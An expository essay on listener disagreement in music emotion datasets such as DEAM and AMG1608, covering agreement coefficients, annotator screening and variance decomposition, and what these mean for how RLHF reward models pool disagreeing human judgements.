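# Learning human values from music emotion labels on which listeners disagree

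## Emotion labels, reward models and why music is the test case

Music emotion recognition is the branch of machine learning that tries to predict, from a recording, which emotion people will hear in the music or feel because of it. Its programs learn from listeners' answers, which differ. In *Affective Music Information Retrieval*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2018) plotted a group of listeners' answers for thirty seconds of ABBA's "Dancing Queen" on a plane with two axes, one running from negative to positive emotion and the other from calm to energetic. Each answer is a small circle. The circles are scattered, with a cross marking their average and an ellipse showing their spread. Wang, Yang and Wang plotted answers for clips by Guns N' Roses, Leonard Cohen and the Everly Brothers the same way, because they think a single label cannot describe what different people perceive in one piece.

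Anyone who trains a program on such a plot has to decide how to handle the scatter. Developers of language models face the same decision when the people who judge a model's answers disagree, and their choice affects how the model treats everyone who uses it.

### What a listener's label records

An affective label is a person's report of an emotion, either as a category ("sad") or as a number on a scale. The two most common scales are valence, which is how negative or positive the emotion is, and arousal, which is how calm or energetic it is. Happiness has positive valence and high arousal, while sadness has negative valence and low arousal. In AMG1608, the dataset on which Wang and colleagues tested their model, 665 people labelled 1,608 clips by clicking on a square, and each click was recorded as a valence and an arousal value between -1 and 1. People who label data are called annotators,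 and in the music studies they are listeners.

Rating emotions only on valence and arousal loses a good deal of detail. Fear and anger get nearly the same ratings, as Strauss, Vigl and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, and so do tenderness and nostalgia. They prefer the Geneva Emotional Music Scale (GEMS), a vocabulary made for music. To build it, the psychologist Marcel Zentner and his colleagues started with 515 emotion words and removed those that people rarely used to describe what music made them feel. The full scale has 45 terms in nine groups: wonder, transcendence, tenderness, nostalgia, peacefulness, joyful activation, power, tension and sadness. The choice of vocabulary also changes how much disagreement a researcher can see. A listener who feels nostalgic and one who feels peaceful may click on the same spot of the valence-arousal plane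 but pick different GEMS words.

An emotion label can describe perceived emotion, which the listener thinks the music expresses, or felt emotion, which the music causes in the listener. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, reviewed a decade of experiments that asked about both. Listeners frequently rated felt emotion the same as expressed emotion or lower, and the gap was smaller for music they liked or had chosen themselves. In the experiment reported in *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, participants felt less tragedy than they perceived in sad pieces, but more romance and merriment.

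Two people can appear to disagree about a song when one is reporting the emotion they perceive in it and the other is reporting the emotion they feel. Most datasets record perceived emotion. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), a survey of the field, lists 47 datasets in its main table and marks only seven as recording felt emotion. Those seven are more interesting for a comparison with human preferences, because how a song makes someone feel seems closer to liking or disliking it than a judgment that it sounds gloomy. Whether either kind of report expresses a value is a separate question.

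### How judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements when nobody can write down the goal as a rule. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians with the same title, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They add that developers commonly penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, in case it learns to exploit faults in the reward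 model.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of somebody preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, *e* to the power -1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so under the model A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

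Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to it. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset.

The standard reward model formula includes the two answers but not the person judging them, so it cannot distinguish individual wavering from disagreement between people. A probability of 0.73 fits a crowd in which everyone wavers and picks A about three times in four. It fits equally well a crowd in which 73 people in 100 always pick A and the other 27 never do.

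The parallel with music has limits. Most music datasets hold ratings, not comparisons. In a few, such as MusAV, listeners compared two tracks, but they judged which had the higher valence or arousal, not which they would rather hear. A person or a playlist program may also use or ignore a mood predictor's estimate, whereas another model learns to raise a reward model's score. Findings from one field therefore need checking before anyone relies on them in the other.

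### Three songs

A small invented example makes the choice concrete. Ten listeners rate how pleasant each of three songs makes them feel, from -1 to 1.

| Song | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five of 0.8, five of -0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| B | ten of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | ten of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Every rating of Song A lies 0.8 from the mean of 0, so its variance is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. The ratings of the other two songs do not vary, so their variance is 0.

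Someone who trains a model on the average gives it the targets 0, 0 and 0.1. Songs A and B then have the same target, and Song C, which mildly pleases everybody, ranks highest, even though half the listeners like A much more. A distributional target records how the judgements spread, so the model can distinguish A from B and learns that A draws strong reactions in both directions. It still cannot predict which listener will have which reaction. That requires a listener-specific model, whose prediction depends on who is judging. With enough information about each listener, it would predict 0.8 for one person and -0.8 for another.

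Pluralistic alignment, which concerns a different stage of the problem, aims to design AI systems that serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting one pooled preference. A music service designed this way might warn that listeners disagree about Song A, or offer it alongside an alternative and let the listener choose. It would probably need a distribution or a listener-specific model, because storing only the average discards the disagreement among listeners.

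### What music offers and what it lacks

A program can check a model's solution to an equation, but it has no correct answer against which to check the mood of a song. Developers now train models directly on such checks. Lambert treats this as a separate branch of training and assigns style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences to RLHF. Musical mood clearly belongs with these. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give it as an obvious case in which the assumption of one correct label fails. A researcher who finds that listeners disagree about a song cannot look up who was right, and so has to take the disagreement seriously.

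Music emotion data also suit this purpose unusually well because many people rate each clip. AMG1608 has between 15 and 32 raters per clip, Emotify, which was collected through an online game, has about 20 per song, and Strauss and colleagues used between 10 and 40 for each excerpt in EMMA. By contrast, HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, has three annotators per post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in that collection, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post. If five of ten listeners rate a clip 0.8 and the other five rate it -0.8, the split is much harder to explain as a mistake.

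Many music datasets also keep the individual ratings, and some listeners rated a lot of songs. In AMG1608, 46 people labelled more than 150 clips each, enough to make it useful for studying models of a single person. Individual ratings matter because felt emotion varies far more from person to person within a country than between countries, according to *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (Yurdum, Simson and colleagues, 2026). Not all ratings are published, though. The PMEmo team collected GEMS ratings for a dataset of song choruses but published only valence and arousal. The usual practice for language models has been worse. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either had one annotator per item or merged several annotators' labels into one. HelpSteer2, one such dataset, at first included only the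 mean of its annotators' scores, and the individual scores were added later.

Music emotion labels are convenient for research because the stakes are low, but this is also their main weakness as a model for other kinds of labels. Labeling a wistful song "calm" harms nobody, but when a majority of annotators decides that a slur is merely offensive, the decision may harm the people it targets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* argues that in such cases "averaging presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact". It extends this concern to reward models only as a hypothesis, which its single dataset cannot establish.

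There is a second weakness, and it seems to me the more serious of the two for anyone hoping to generalise.

In music, one listener's answer rarely constrains another's. A streaming service can play Song A only to the five people who love it. But a court, in Xu and colleagues' example, must issue one binding ruling even when its judges disagree, and a moderator must either remove a post or leave it up. When a single decision has to cover everybody, even a perfect prediction of each person's view doesn't determine whose view should prevail. Music is therefore useful for testing whether a model represents disagreement accurately, but not very useful for learning how to settle it.

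### From noise to signal

Researchers did not always want to represent disagreement. Wang and colleagues recall that early work on music emotion either assumed that listeners would reach a consensus or discarded the pieces on which they did not. The first practice would have treated Song A as if it were Song B, and the second would have discarded Song A. Language researchers did much the same. They considered a dataset good if its annotators agreed, and they blamed disagreement on careless workers or vague instructions.

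Aroyo and Welty argued against this view using evidence from medical text, where one might expect firm answers. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two terms, such as antibiotics and typhus. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. But the workers split over a sentence reporting that, with antibiotics in short supply, people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Their disagreement reflected the sentence's vagueness, since it hints at a link between antibiotics and typhus without stating one. Stricter guidelines eliminated such disagreement but did not improve the labels. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement "is not noise but signal". However, they still counted workers who constantly disagreed with the crowd, and agreed with no one else in particular, as low quality.

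Later authors went further. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve legitimate variation in labels as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title), because it reflects the plurality of human values, and not only to improve a model's performance. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) applies the point to RLHF, where the way disagreement is handled determines which interpretations reach the learning system. For emotion in text, *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes the pooled label as a "statistical compromise", detached from how any one annotator reads the passage.

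Some of the old consensus among annotators may not have been real. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found reports from crowd workers that clients disapproved of subjective answers and could refuse to pay for them. These workers have a reason to guess what others will say. The same pressure applies to music, since many of its datasets also come from paid crowds. *Are We There Yet?* lists low agreement with other raters among the grounds for filtering out an annotation, but cautions that personal characteristics can make people rate the same music differently.

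The newer view can also go too far. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that pooling may erase real differences in values, but object that both camps assume an annotator's answer expresses a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. By their standard, the five ratings of -0.8 for Song A would be good evidence of a lasting dislike only if the same five people gave roughly the same ratings when they heard the song again.

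## How much listeners disagree and how it is measured

It is easy to see that ten listeners split over Song A, but 1,608 clips are too many to inspect this way, so researchers summarise the disagreement in a dataset with an agreement coefficient. The average gap between two people's ratings is not enough, because its significance depends on how varied the music is. A gap of two points on a nine-point scale is small if the clips range from funeral marches to dance hits, but large if they are all gentle piano ballads.

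### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha takes the range of the music into account by dividing one disagreement by another:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When every clip has the same number of ratings, the observed disagreement, *D*<sub>o</sub>, is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same clip. The expected disagreement, *D*<sub>e</sub>, is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, whichever clips they belong to. Alpha is 1 if everybody gives each clip the same rating. It is 0 if two ratings of the same clip differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

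Suppose two listeners rate the valence of three clips from 1 to 9.

| Clip | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The observed disagreement is 8/3, or about 2.67. The six ratings form 15 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 120, so the expected disagreement is 8. Alpha is 1 - 2.67/8, or 0.67. Squared differences suit a scale with equal steps. When only the order of the steps is certain, researchers use a version of alpha based on ranks.

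The same calculation for Songs A, B and C gives an alpha of about -0.06, although all ten listeners agree exactly about B and about C. All the observed disagreement comes from Song A, and the three averages are so close that the listeners have almost no difference between songs to agree on. A low alpha can therefore mean that people disagree about the music, that the clips are too alike, or both.

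### Cronbach's alpha

Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions in a questionnaire all measure the same thing. In music studies the listeners take the place of the questions. For *k* listeners,

$$\alpha_C = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i V_i}{V_{total}}\right)$$

where *V*<sub>i</sub> is the variance of one listener's ratings across the clips and *V*<sub>total</sub> is the variance of the listeners' summed ratings. If listeners go up and down together, their sums vary much more than their separate ratings would suggest. In the table above, the two listeners' variances are 6 and 0.67. Their sums are 6, 10 and 14, with a variance of 10.67, so Cronbach's alpha is 2 × (1 - 6.67/10.67), or 0.75.

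If Listener 2 rates every clip two points higher, Cronbach's alpha stays at 0.75, because adding a constant doesn't change any variance, but Krippendorff's alpha falls from 0.67 to 0.36. Cronbach's alpha also describes the listeners' combined score rather than a typical individual's rating, so it tends to rise as a researcher adds listeners, even if no two of them agree more closely.

### DEAM and the movement of emotion within a song

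The MediaEval Database for Emotional Analysis in Music (DEAM) illustrates how much the choice of coefficient matters. In *Developing a benchmark for emotional analysis of music*, Aljanaki, Yang and Soleymani (2017) describe how they and their colleagues assembled it over three years for a contest in which programs tracked the emotion in music as it changed. It contains 1,802 items: 1,744 excerpts of 45 seconds and 58 full-length songs. Listeners moved a marker while the music played to show the valence and arousal it expressed, each on a separate scale. They then rated the whole excerpt from 1 to 9.

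Most of the listeners were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they had to pass a test first. In *1000 Songs for Emotional Analysis of Music*, Soleymani, Caro and colleagues (2013) played applicants two clips with strong shifts of emotion and asked whether valence and arousal were going up or down. Applicants also had to identify the genre and write two or three sentences about the music. Of the 778 people who took the test, 287 passed, and 100 went on to rate music. The organisers then checked how well workers agreed with one another on each batch before giving them access to the next. For the last year's songs, they recruited three of the five annotators per song from the most successful earlier workers, and the other two worked in a laboratory.

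Aljanaki and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha separately for every song and then averaged it over each year's songs.

| Year | Music | Listeners per item | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 744 excerpts | at least 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2014 | 1,000 excerpts | at least 10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 2015 | 58 full songs | 5 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Each alpha compares moments within one song, after an adjustment meant to bring every listener's average to the same level, so it doesn't measure whether listeners agree about which songs are sad. If one listener hears a song go from gloomy to neutral and another hears it go from cheerful to ecstatic, their curves can have the same shape and an alpha of 1. Conversely, ten people may all find a lament sad from start to finish, but alpha will be close to 0 if the small movements of their markers have nothing in common.

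The averages are also somewhat higher than the raw results would give, because Aljanaki and colleagues set every negative Cronbach's alpha to 0, reasoning that only positive values are informative. Alpha is negative when listeners' curves tend to move in opposite directions. If half the songs had an alpha of 0.4 and the other half -0.4, this rule would raise the average from 0 to 0.2. Agreement also varied a great deal between songs. In 2013 the standard deviation of the arousal alphas was 0.28, as large as their average.

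Because Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of listeners, Aljanaki and colleagues also fitted one smooth curve over time to all the listeners' ratings of a song and calculated how much of the variation it explained. For arousal, the average was 13% in 2013, 14% in 2014 and 44% in 2015. For valence, the averages were 13%, 10% and 37%.

Both checks suggest a real improvement in 2015. Aljanaki and colleagues attribute it to the laboratory workers, the use of complete songs and a new rule that annotators listen to the music before rating it. The choice of songs probably helped too, because they had deliberately picked the 2015 songs for their changes of emotion, and listeners can only agree about a change if the music contains one. Listeners' ratings still began to converge only around the 13th second, so the organisers dropped the first 15 seconds from the benchmark data.

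### Agreement about whole clips

AMG1608's listeners, most of them from Mechanical Turk, rated the general emotion of each 30-second clip rather than its moment-to-moment changes. One listener might rate 12 clips and another 924. Wang and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. An alpha of 0.31 means that the squared difference between two listeners' ratings of the same clip averaged 69% of the squared difference between two ratings picked at random.

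Wang and colleagues call their figure an average across the clips, which is puzzling. For a single clip, the observed and expected disagreement are equal, so alpha is always 0. They presumably averaged over groups of clips, and the grouping could affect the result.

DEAM's whole-excerpt ratings allow a closer comparison and show how unstable such figures can be. Soleymani, Caro and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 for valence and 0.35 for arousal in the original 1,000 clips of 2013. A year later, the organisers had removed 256 excerpts that came from the same song as another excerpt. *Emotional analysis of music* (Soleymani, Wiering and colleagues, 2014) reported 0.54 and 0.55 for the remaining 744 but did not explain the rise.

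Removing the 256 duplicate clips is unlikely to explain the rise in agreement. If the expected disagreement stayed about the same, listeners must have disagreed about the duplicates roughly 1.3 times as much as random pairing would produce, which is implausible for clips that were included twice by accident. Something in the calculation probably changed. Agreement about movement within a clip fell instead. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how similarly listeners rank the moments of a clip, dropped between the 2013 and 2014 papers from 0.28 to 0.21 for valence and from 0.23 to 0.17 for arousal.

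### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Comparing these numbers gives very little evidence that AMG1608's listeners agreed less than DEAM's did in 2015, because one figure concerns differences between clips and the other concerns changes within a song.

Two datasets that use the same coefficient and the same task can still have different agreement scores because they contain different music. If both ratings of Clip 1 in the small table above go up by one point and both ratings of Clip 3 go down by one, the pairs become 3 and 5, 5 and 5, and 7 and 5. The two listeners are still as far apart on every clip, but Krippendorff's alpha drops from 0.67 to 0.17 because the ratings now vary less from clip to clip. A researcher who collects only extreme examples will get a higher alpha than one who samples ordinary pop, even if the listeners disagree by the same amount.

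Datasets also differ in the number of listeners and the kind of label. Chua, Makris and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting emotion from music videos*, list 5 to 10 annotations per item for DEAM, 7 to 23 for MoodSwings (a collection of 15-second pop clips) and 16 to 48 for Emotify, a game whose players chose words from the Geneva scale for the emotions they felt. Cronbach's alpha would favour Emotify simply because it has more annotations per item. Agreement in Emotify also depends heavily on the emotion, which a single figure would hide. Aljanaki, Wiering and Veltkamp (2014), in *Collecting annotations for induced musical emotion via online game with a purpose*, found players most consistent about tenderness, power and joyful activation, and least consistent about amazement, sadness and solemnity. Agreement did not differ significantly between rock, pop, classical and electronic music.

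Comparisons within one dataset are safer than comparisons between datasets. AMG1608's listeners agreed more about arousal than about valence, as did DEAM's in 2014 and 2015. In 2013, however, DEAM's listeners followed changes in valence slightly more consistently than changes in arousal.

### A stable average of people who disagree

An alpha of 0.31 sounds too low for the average ratings in AMG1608 to be of any use. In fact they are quite dependable. Part of the variation in a person's ratings comes from differences between clips that listeners in general recognise. Call this share the reliability of a single listener, *ρ*. The remainder, 1 - *ρ*, is particular to that listener or that occasion. Averaging *k* listeners keeps the common part and divides the variance of the remainder by *k*, provided that their individual deviations are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore

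$$\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, is close to a single-listener reliability, so 0.31 can serve as a rough value of *ρ*. For 20 listeners, the formula gives about 0.90, which is the expected correlation between their average ratings and those of another 20 people from the same population who rated the same clips. AMG1608's clips have 15 to 32 raters each, which gives values from 0.87 to 0.93. With only three listeners, the value would be 0.57.

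Recruiting more listeners makes the average rating more precise, but it does not make the listeners agree more. The reliability of one person's ratings is still 0.31. If Song A divided a whole population as evenly as it divides the ten listeners, the average of 20 people drawn at random would typically fall within about 0.18 of zero, and the average of 2,000 people within about 0.02, although nobody in the population would give the song a rating that close to zero.

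Dataset documentation can obscure this distinction. *DEAM*, the database manual by Soleymani, Aljanaki and Yang (2018), describes the standard deviation of the ratings as an indication of "the margin of error". For Song A, the standard deviation of 0.8 measures how far listeners are from the average. The uncertainty of the average itself is 0.8 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.25. Calling the 0.8 an error suggests that the song has a true position near 0 and that the ten listeners misjudged it. The database includes the raw ratings, so others can test different ways of combining them.

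The Spearman-Brown formula can also be used in reverse to estimate single-listener reliability, which makes DEAM's yearly figures more comparable. For arousal, the 2013 alpha of 0.28 from ten listeners implies a single-listener reliability of about 0.04, and the 2015 alpha of 0.66 from five listeners implies about 0.28. These estimates are rough because the published alphas are averages with negative values set to 0, but they suggest that agreement about arousal improved much more than the alphas alone indicate.

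### Does screening remove error or dissent?

Some ratings in any crowdsourced dataset are wrong. In DEAM's first year, some browsers failed to record the marker's movement, and some workers did not understand the task or did not engage with it. Those ratings are not worth keeping for the sake of diversity, but a faulty rating may look the same as an unusual opinion, and a screen based on agreement cannot distinguish them.

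Suppose that seven of ten listeners rate a song 0.8 and the other three rate it -0.8, for an average of 0.32. If a researcher drops the three because they disagree with most of the group, the average rises to 0.8. This improves the data if the three were clicking carelessly, but if they really heard the song differently, it makes a divided response look unanimous. Agreement rises in either case, so a higher agreement coefficient is not evidence that the screening worked.

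For DEAM's 2015 data, workers had kept their access to the task partly by agreeing with each other, and the organisers then chose three annotators per song from the most successful of them. The alpha of 0.66 therefore shows how much such a selected group can agree, and is weaker evidence about listeners in general.

The organisers also screened the music for the 2015 contest, selecting training clips by how consistently people had rated them and keeping 431 of 1,744. This makes sense for a contest about predicting one agreed curve, since a program can hardly learn from a curve that doesn't reflect how anyone heard the music. But it is close to the old practice of discarding disputed pieces.

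A gentler method is to keep every rating but give some less weight. Wang and colleagues fit a bell-shaped distribution to each clip's ratings and reduce the influence of those far from its centre, because some annotators may be unreliable. In a pilot study, the weighting helped their model predict the spread of ratings, but predictions of the average were better without it, so the outlying ratings did carry some information. When listeners are divided, the method can also give the most weight to a rating that no one else shares. If an eleventh listener rated Song A 0, that rating would get about 1.7 times the weight of any other.

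Asking workers how sure they are doesn't help much. In 2014, DEAM's annotators reported their confidence, and none said they were very uncertain. Aljanaki and colleagues suspect that the paid workers didn't want to seem incompetent. This fits with Munir and colleagues' finding that crowd workers complained about being refused payment.

It is better to test annotators against their own ratings than against the group's, because this protects a minority who disagree consistently. *Memo2496* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2025) did this for a collection of 2,496 instrumental tracks. Annotators first practised on extreme examples and then rated 20 tracks, one of which was secretly repeated. Anyone whose two ratings of that track were more than 0.25 apart on the valence-arousal plane had to retrain. However, one repeated track is not much evidence of consistency, and someone who gave every track the same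 rating would also pass.

Li and colleagues also replaced the crowd workers with 30 music specialists, all trained in theory and able to play an instrument, and assigned 20 of them to rate the perceived emotion of each track. They reasoned that crowd workers disagree mainly because they lack musical expertise, so specialists should agree more and produce less noise. This may explain some of the disagreement about perceived emotion, since a trained listener may notice a shift in harmony that others miss. But Li and colleagues don't report how much the specialists agreed with each other, though 20 ratings per track would be plenty to calculate this. They base their claim of reduced label noise on the annotators' training and on the repeated track.

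Close agreement among the specialists would not show that training had made them more accurate. They were all between 18 and 28 and affiliated with one university in southern China, so they could also agree because they had learned the same conventions and grown up with similar music. To separate these explanations, researchers would need untrained listeners to rate the same tracks twice. If their answers changed from one hearing to the next, much of the crowd's disagreement would be error. If each person gave the same answer again and still differed from the specialists, using the specialists' labels would replace how one group hears the music with how another group hears it.

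## Why listeners disagree

A second rating from the same person is valuable because any single rating mixes several influences. Statisticians write it as a sum. When listener *j* rates song *i* on occasion *t*, the rating is

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + s_i + l_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

where *μ* is the average of all the ratings.

The song effect, *s*<sub>i</sub>, is how far listeners in general rate the song above or below that average. A lullaby, for example, has a low song effect for arousal because nearly everyone gives it a low rating. The listener effect, *l*<sub>j</sub>, is how far one person's ratings lie above or below the average across all songs. It may be high because the person is cheerful or because they never use the bottom half of a scale.

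The song-by-listener effect, *g*<sub>ij</sub>, is specific to one person's response to one song, and is close to what people ordinarily call taste. It need not come from the sound. *Affective Idiosyncratic Responses to Music* (CH-Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes associations with past experiences among the ways music evokes emotion. For example, a dull ballad may delight a couple who danced to it at their wedding. The error, *e*<sub>ijt</sub>, is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as a misclick or a bad mood.

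Here is the sum for one of the five listeners who gave Song A 0.8:

| Part of the rating | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Song effect | -0.03 | -0.03 | 0.07 |
| Listener effect | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Taste and error together | 0.53 | -0.27 | -0.27 |
| Rating | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

The listener effect of 0.27 makes this person look like a generous rater, although they rated B and C exactly as everyone else did. Their enthusiasm for Song A raised their average, but it would hardly have done so if they had rated a hundred songs.

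### Separating taste from error

The table puts taste and error in one row because they can't be separated when each listener rates each song only once. The 0.53 could come from a lasting love of Song A or from a good mood that afternoon. Recruiting more listeners doesn't help, because each new listener's ratings also mix the two in unknown proportions.

If the same person rates the same song twice, everything except the error cancels out of the difference:

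$$y_{ij1} - y_{ij2} = e_{ij1} - e_{ij2}$$

When a listener rates the same piece twice and the errors are independent, the average squared difference between the two ratings is twice the error variance. Suppose that taste and error together have a variance of 0.40. If the average squared difference is 0.30, the error variance is 0.15 and taste accounts for the other 0.25. If it is 0.80, error accounts for all 0.40, and the ratings give no evidence of lasting differences in taste.

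The measured error depends on the time between the two ratings. After ten minutes people may remember their first answer, which makes the error look too small. After a year their taste may have changed, and that change is counted as error. Some of the measured error also comes from sincere answers given in different situations, since someone may enjoy a song over afternoon tea but not at work. When CH-Wang and colleagues analysed comments on a Chinese streaming service, they found the most positive ones under songs from playlists tagged for leisurely activities.

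### What happens when people rate music again

In *Development and validation of a standardized emotional music database*, Wu, Huang and Jin (2025) had 234 students rate instrumental excerpts of about a minute each, and secretly repeated some of them. Across 12 repeated excerpts, the first and second ratings correlated at 0.81 for how pleasant the music made the students feel, 0.89 for arousal and 0.78 for liking.

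Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether they correlated individual students' ratings or the averages for each excerpt. If they used individual ratings, error made up about 19% of the variance for valence and 11% for arousal. The rest includes song and listener effects as well as taste, and people with identical opinions would also repeat their ratings reliably. If they used averages, we could learn little from the valence correlation of 0.81 about how consistent any one student was, because averaging over more than a hundred students removes most individual error. The students also repeated their ratings within a single session of about an hour.

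There is similar evidence for perceived emotion. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* reports a test in which people identified the emotion in short sung phrases on two occasions. Consistency was measured with kappa, which is 1 if everyone repeats their answers and 0 if the answers match only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was 0.77 for phrases sung with strong emotional intensity and 0.68 for those sung with normal intensity. However, the singers acted out one emotion at a time, and the emotion in most songs is less obvious.

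Music that people choose themselves may produce less stable reactions. In *Variability in Prefrontal Hemodynamic Response during Exposure to Repeated Self-Selected Music Excerpts*, a brain-imaging study, participants heard six songs they had chosen four times each, and the emotions they reported "were not similar" from one hearing to the next. Reactions to songs with personal meaning may depend more on the listener's mood, or repetition may have dulled the songs' effect.

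The best example of fully separating taste from error comes from a study of how much people like voices, not which emotions they feel. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, 2024) recorded 22 trained singers performing the same three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words to an adult and to an infant. Sixty-two listeners rated all 330 recordings from 1 to 9 twice, usually about a week apart. A listener's two sets of ratings typically correlated at about 0.49, so roughly half the variation within one person's ratings was error.

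Even so, the stable half was mostly personal. Bruder and colleagues found that taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the combined variation from taste and shared preferences, depending on the style. If the listener effect also counts as personal, the personal share rises to between 80% and 90%.

It is hard to decide whether a listener's consistently lower ratings should count as disagreement. Bruder and colleagues give the example of three recordings with average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, which one listener rates 1, 2 and 3. This listener may agree with everyone else but mark harshly, or may like all three recordings less. Repeating the ratings cannot settle this, because they would be low again in either case.

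### Songs, listeners and countries

A study of felt emotion in music faces the same difficulty. Yurdum and colleagues collected about 3.5 million ratings from 124,394 people in 189 countries through an online game about musical style. The recordings were 276 excerpts from American hits of 1951 to 2019 and 118 songs from 86 mostly small-scale societies, sung for dancing, soothing infants, healing the sick or expressing love. After each excerpt, players saw three emotion words drawn at random from a 25-word version of the Geneva scale and rated from 1 to 4 how strongly the music had made them feel each one.

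Yurdum and colleagues reduced these words to two dimensions that closely matched valence and arousal. They estimated how much of the variance came from the song, the listener and the listener's country, using only countries with at least 400 participants. That left 19 countries for the popular songs and 44 for the unfamiliar ones.

For popular music, listeners within a country varied 12 times as much as countries did on valence, and 10 times as much on arousal. Songs varied 4 times as much as countries on valence and 77 times as much on arousal. Dividing one ratio by the other removes the countries and compares listeners directly with songs. On valence, 12/4 is 3, so listeners varied about three times as much as songs. On arousal, 10/77 is 0.13, so they varied only about an eighth as much. As shares of the variance that the three sources explain together, the results are:

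| Source | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Listener | 71% | 11% |
| Song | 24% | 88% |
| Country | 6% | 1% |

It makes sense that listeners agree more about arousal (how energetic they feel) than valence (how pleasant the feeling is), because arousal depends heavily on tempo and loudness, which are the same for everyone. No feature of the sound predicts valence as consistently. A program given only the recording may therefore be able to predict how energetic a listener will feel, but pleasantness depends more on information about the listener, which the program lacks.

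Country mattered even less for the unfamiliar songs, where listeners varied 33 times as much as countries on valence and 27 times as much on arousal. Average valence ratings from a typical pair of countries also correlated more strongly for the unfamiliar songs (0.93) than for the hits (0.70). Yurdum and colleagues suggest that cultural differences shrink when a style is equally unfamiliar to everyone. They also note that lullabies may work because they affect people predictably, which would make the study's songs unusually easy to agree on.

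### What the ratios measure

The "listener" variance in the 12:1 ratio describes how far people's overall levels differ, such as whether somebody reports more pleasant feelings than others across everything they hear. The statistical model had one term for each country, one for each listener and one for each song, but no song-by-listener term. Taste, in the sense of the equation above, therefore went into the unexplained remainder together with error, so the ratio doesn't show that personal taste outweighs culture.

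As an extreme case, suppose the five people who gave Song A 0.8 give a Song D -0.8, and the five who gave A -0.8 give D 0.8. If the ten listeners rate only these two songs, every listener averages 0 and so does each song. The model would find no variance between listeners or between songs, although the group is as divided as before. For this reason, the 12:1 ratio may well understate how much individuals differ.

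Listeners can also appear to disagree because they use the scale differently. Most words on the Geneva scale describe pleasant states, so a player who readily answers "very much" could get a high valence score without feeling any better than a more reserved player. Yurdum and colleagues excluded people who gave the same rating on every trial, but that doesn't exclude people who only tend towards one end. Subtracting each person's average would remove this habit, but also any real difference in how much people feel overall.

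The country term has the same limitation as the listener term. It measures whether people in one country give higher ratings overall, so it would be zero if Brazilians and Koreans had opposite reactions to particular songs but the same average. The correlations between countries are better evidence of whether reactions to particular songs differ. The correlation for valence in popular music was 0.70, so some songs may please one country more than another. Part of the gap between 0.70 and 1 must be chance, though, because a typical country in that analysis had 681 listeners who each heard up to eight of the hits, or about 20 people per song.

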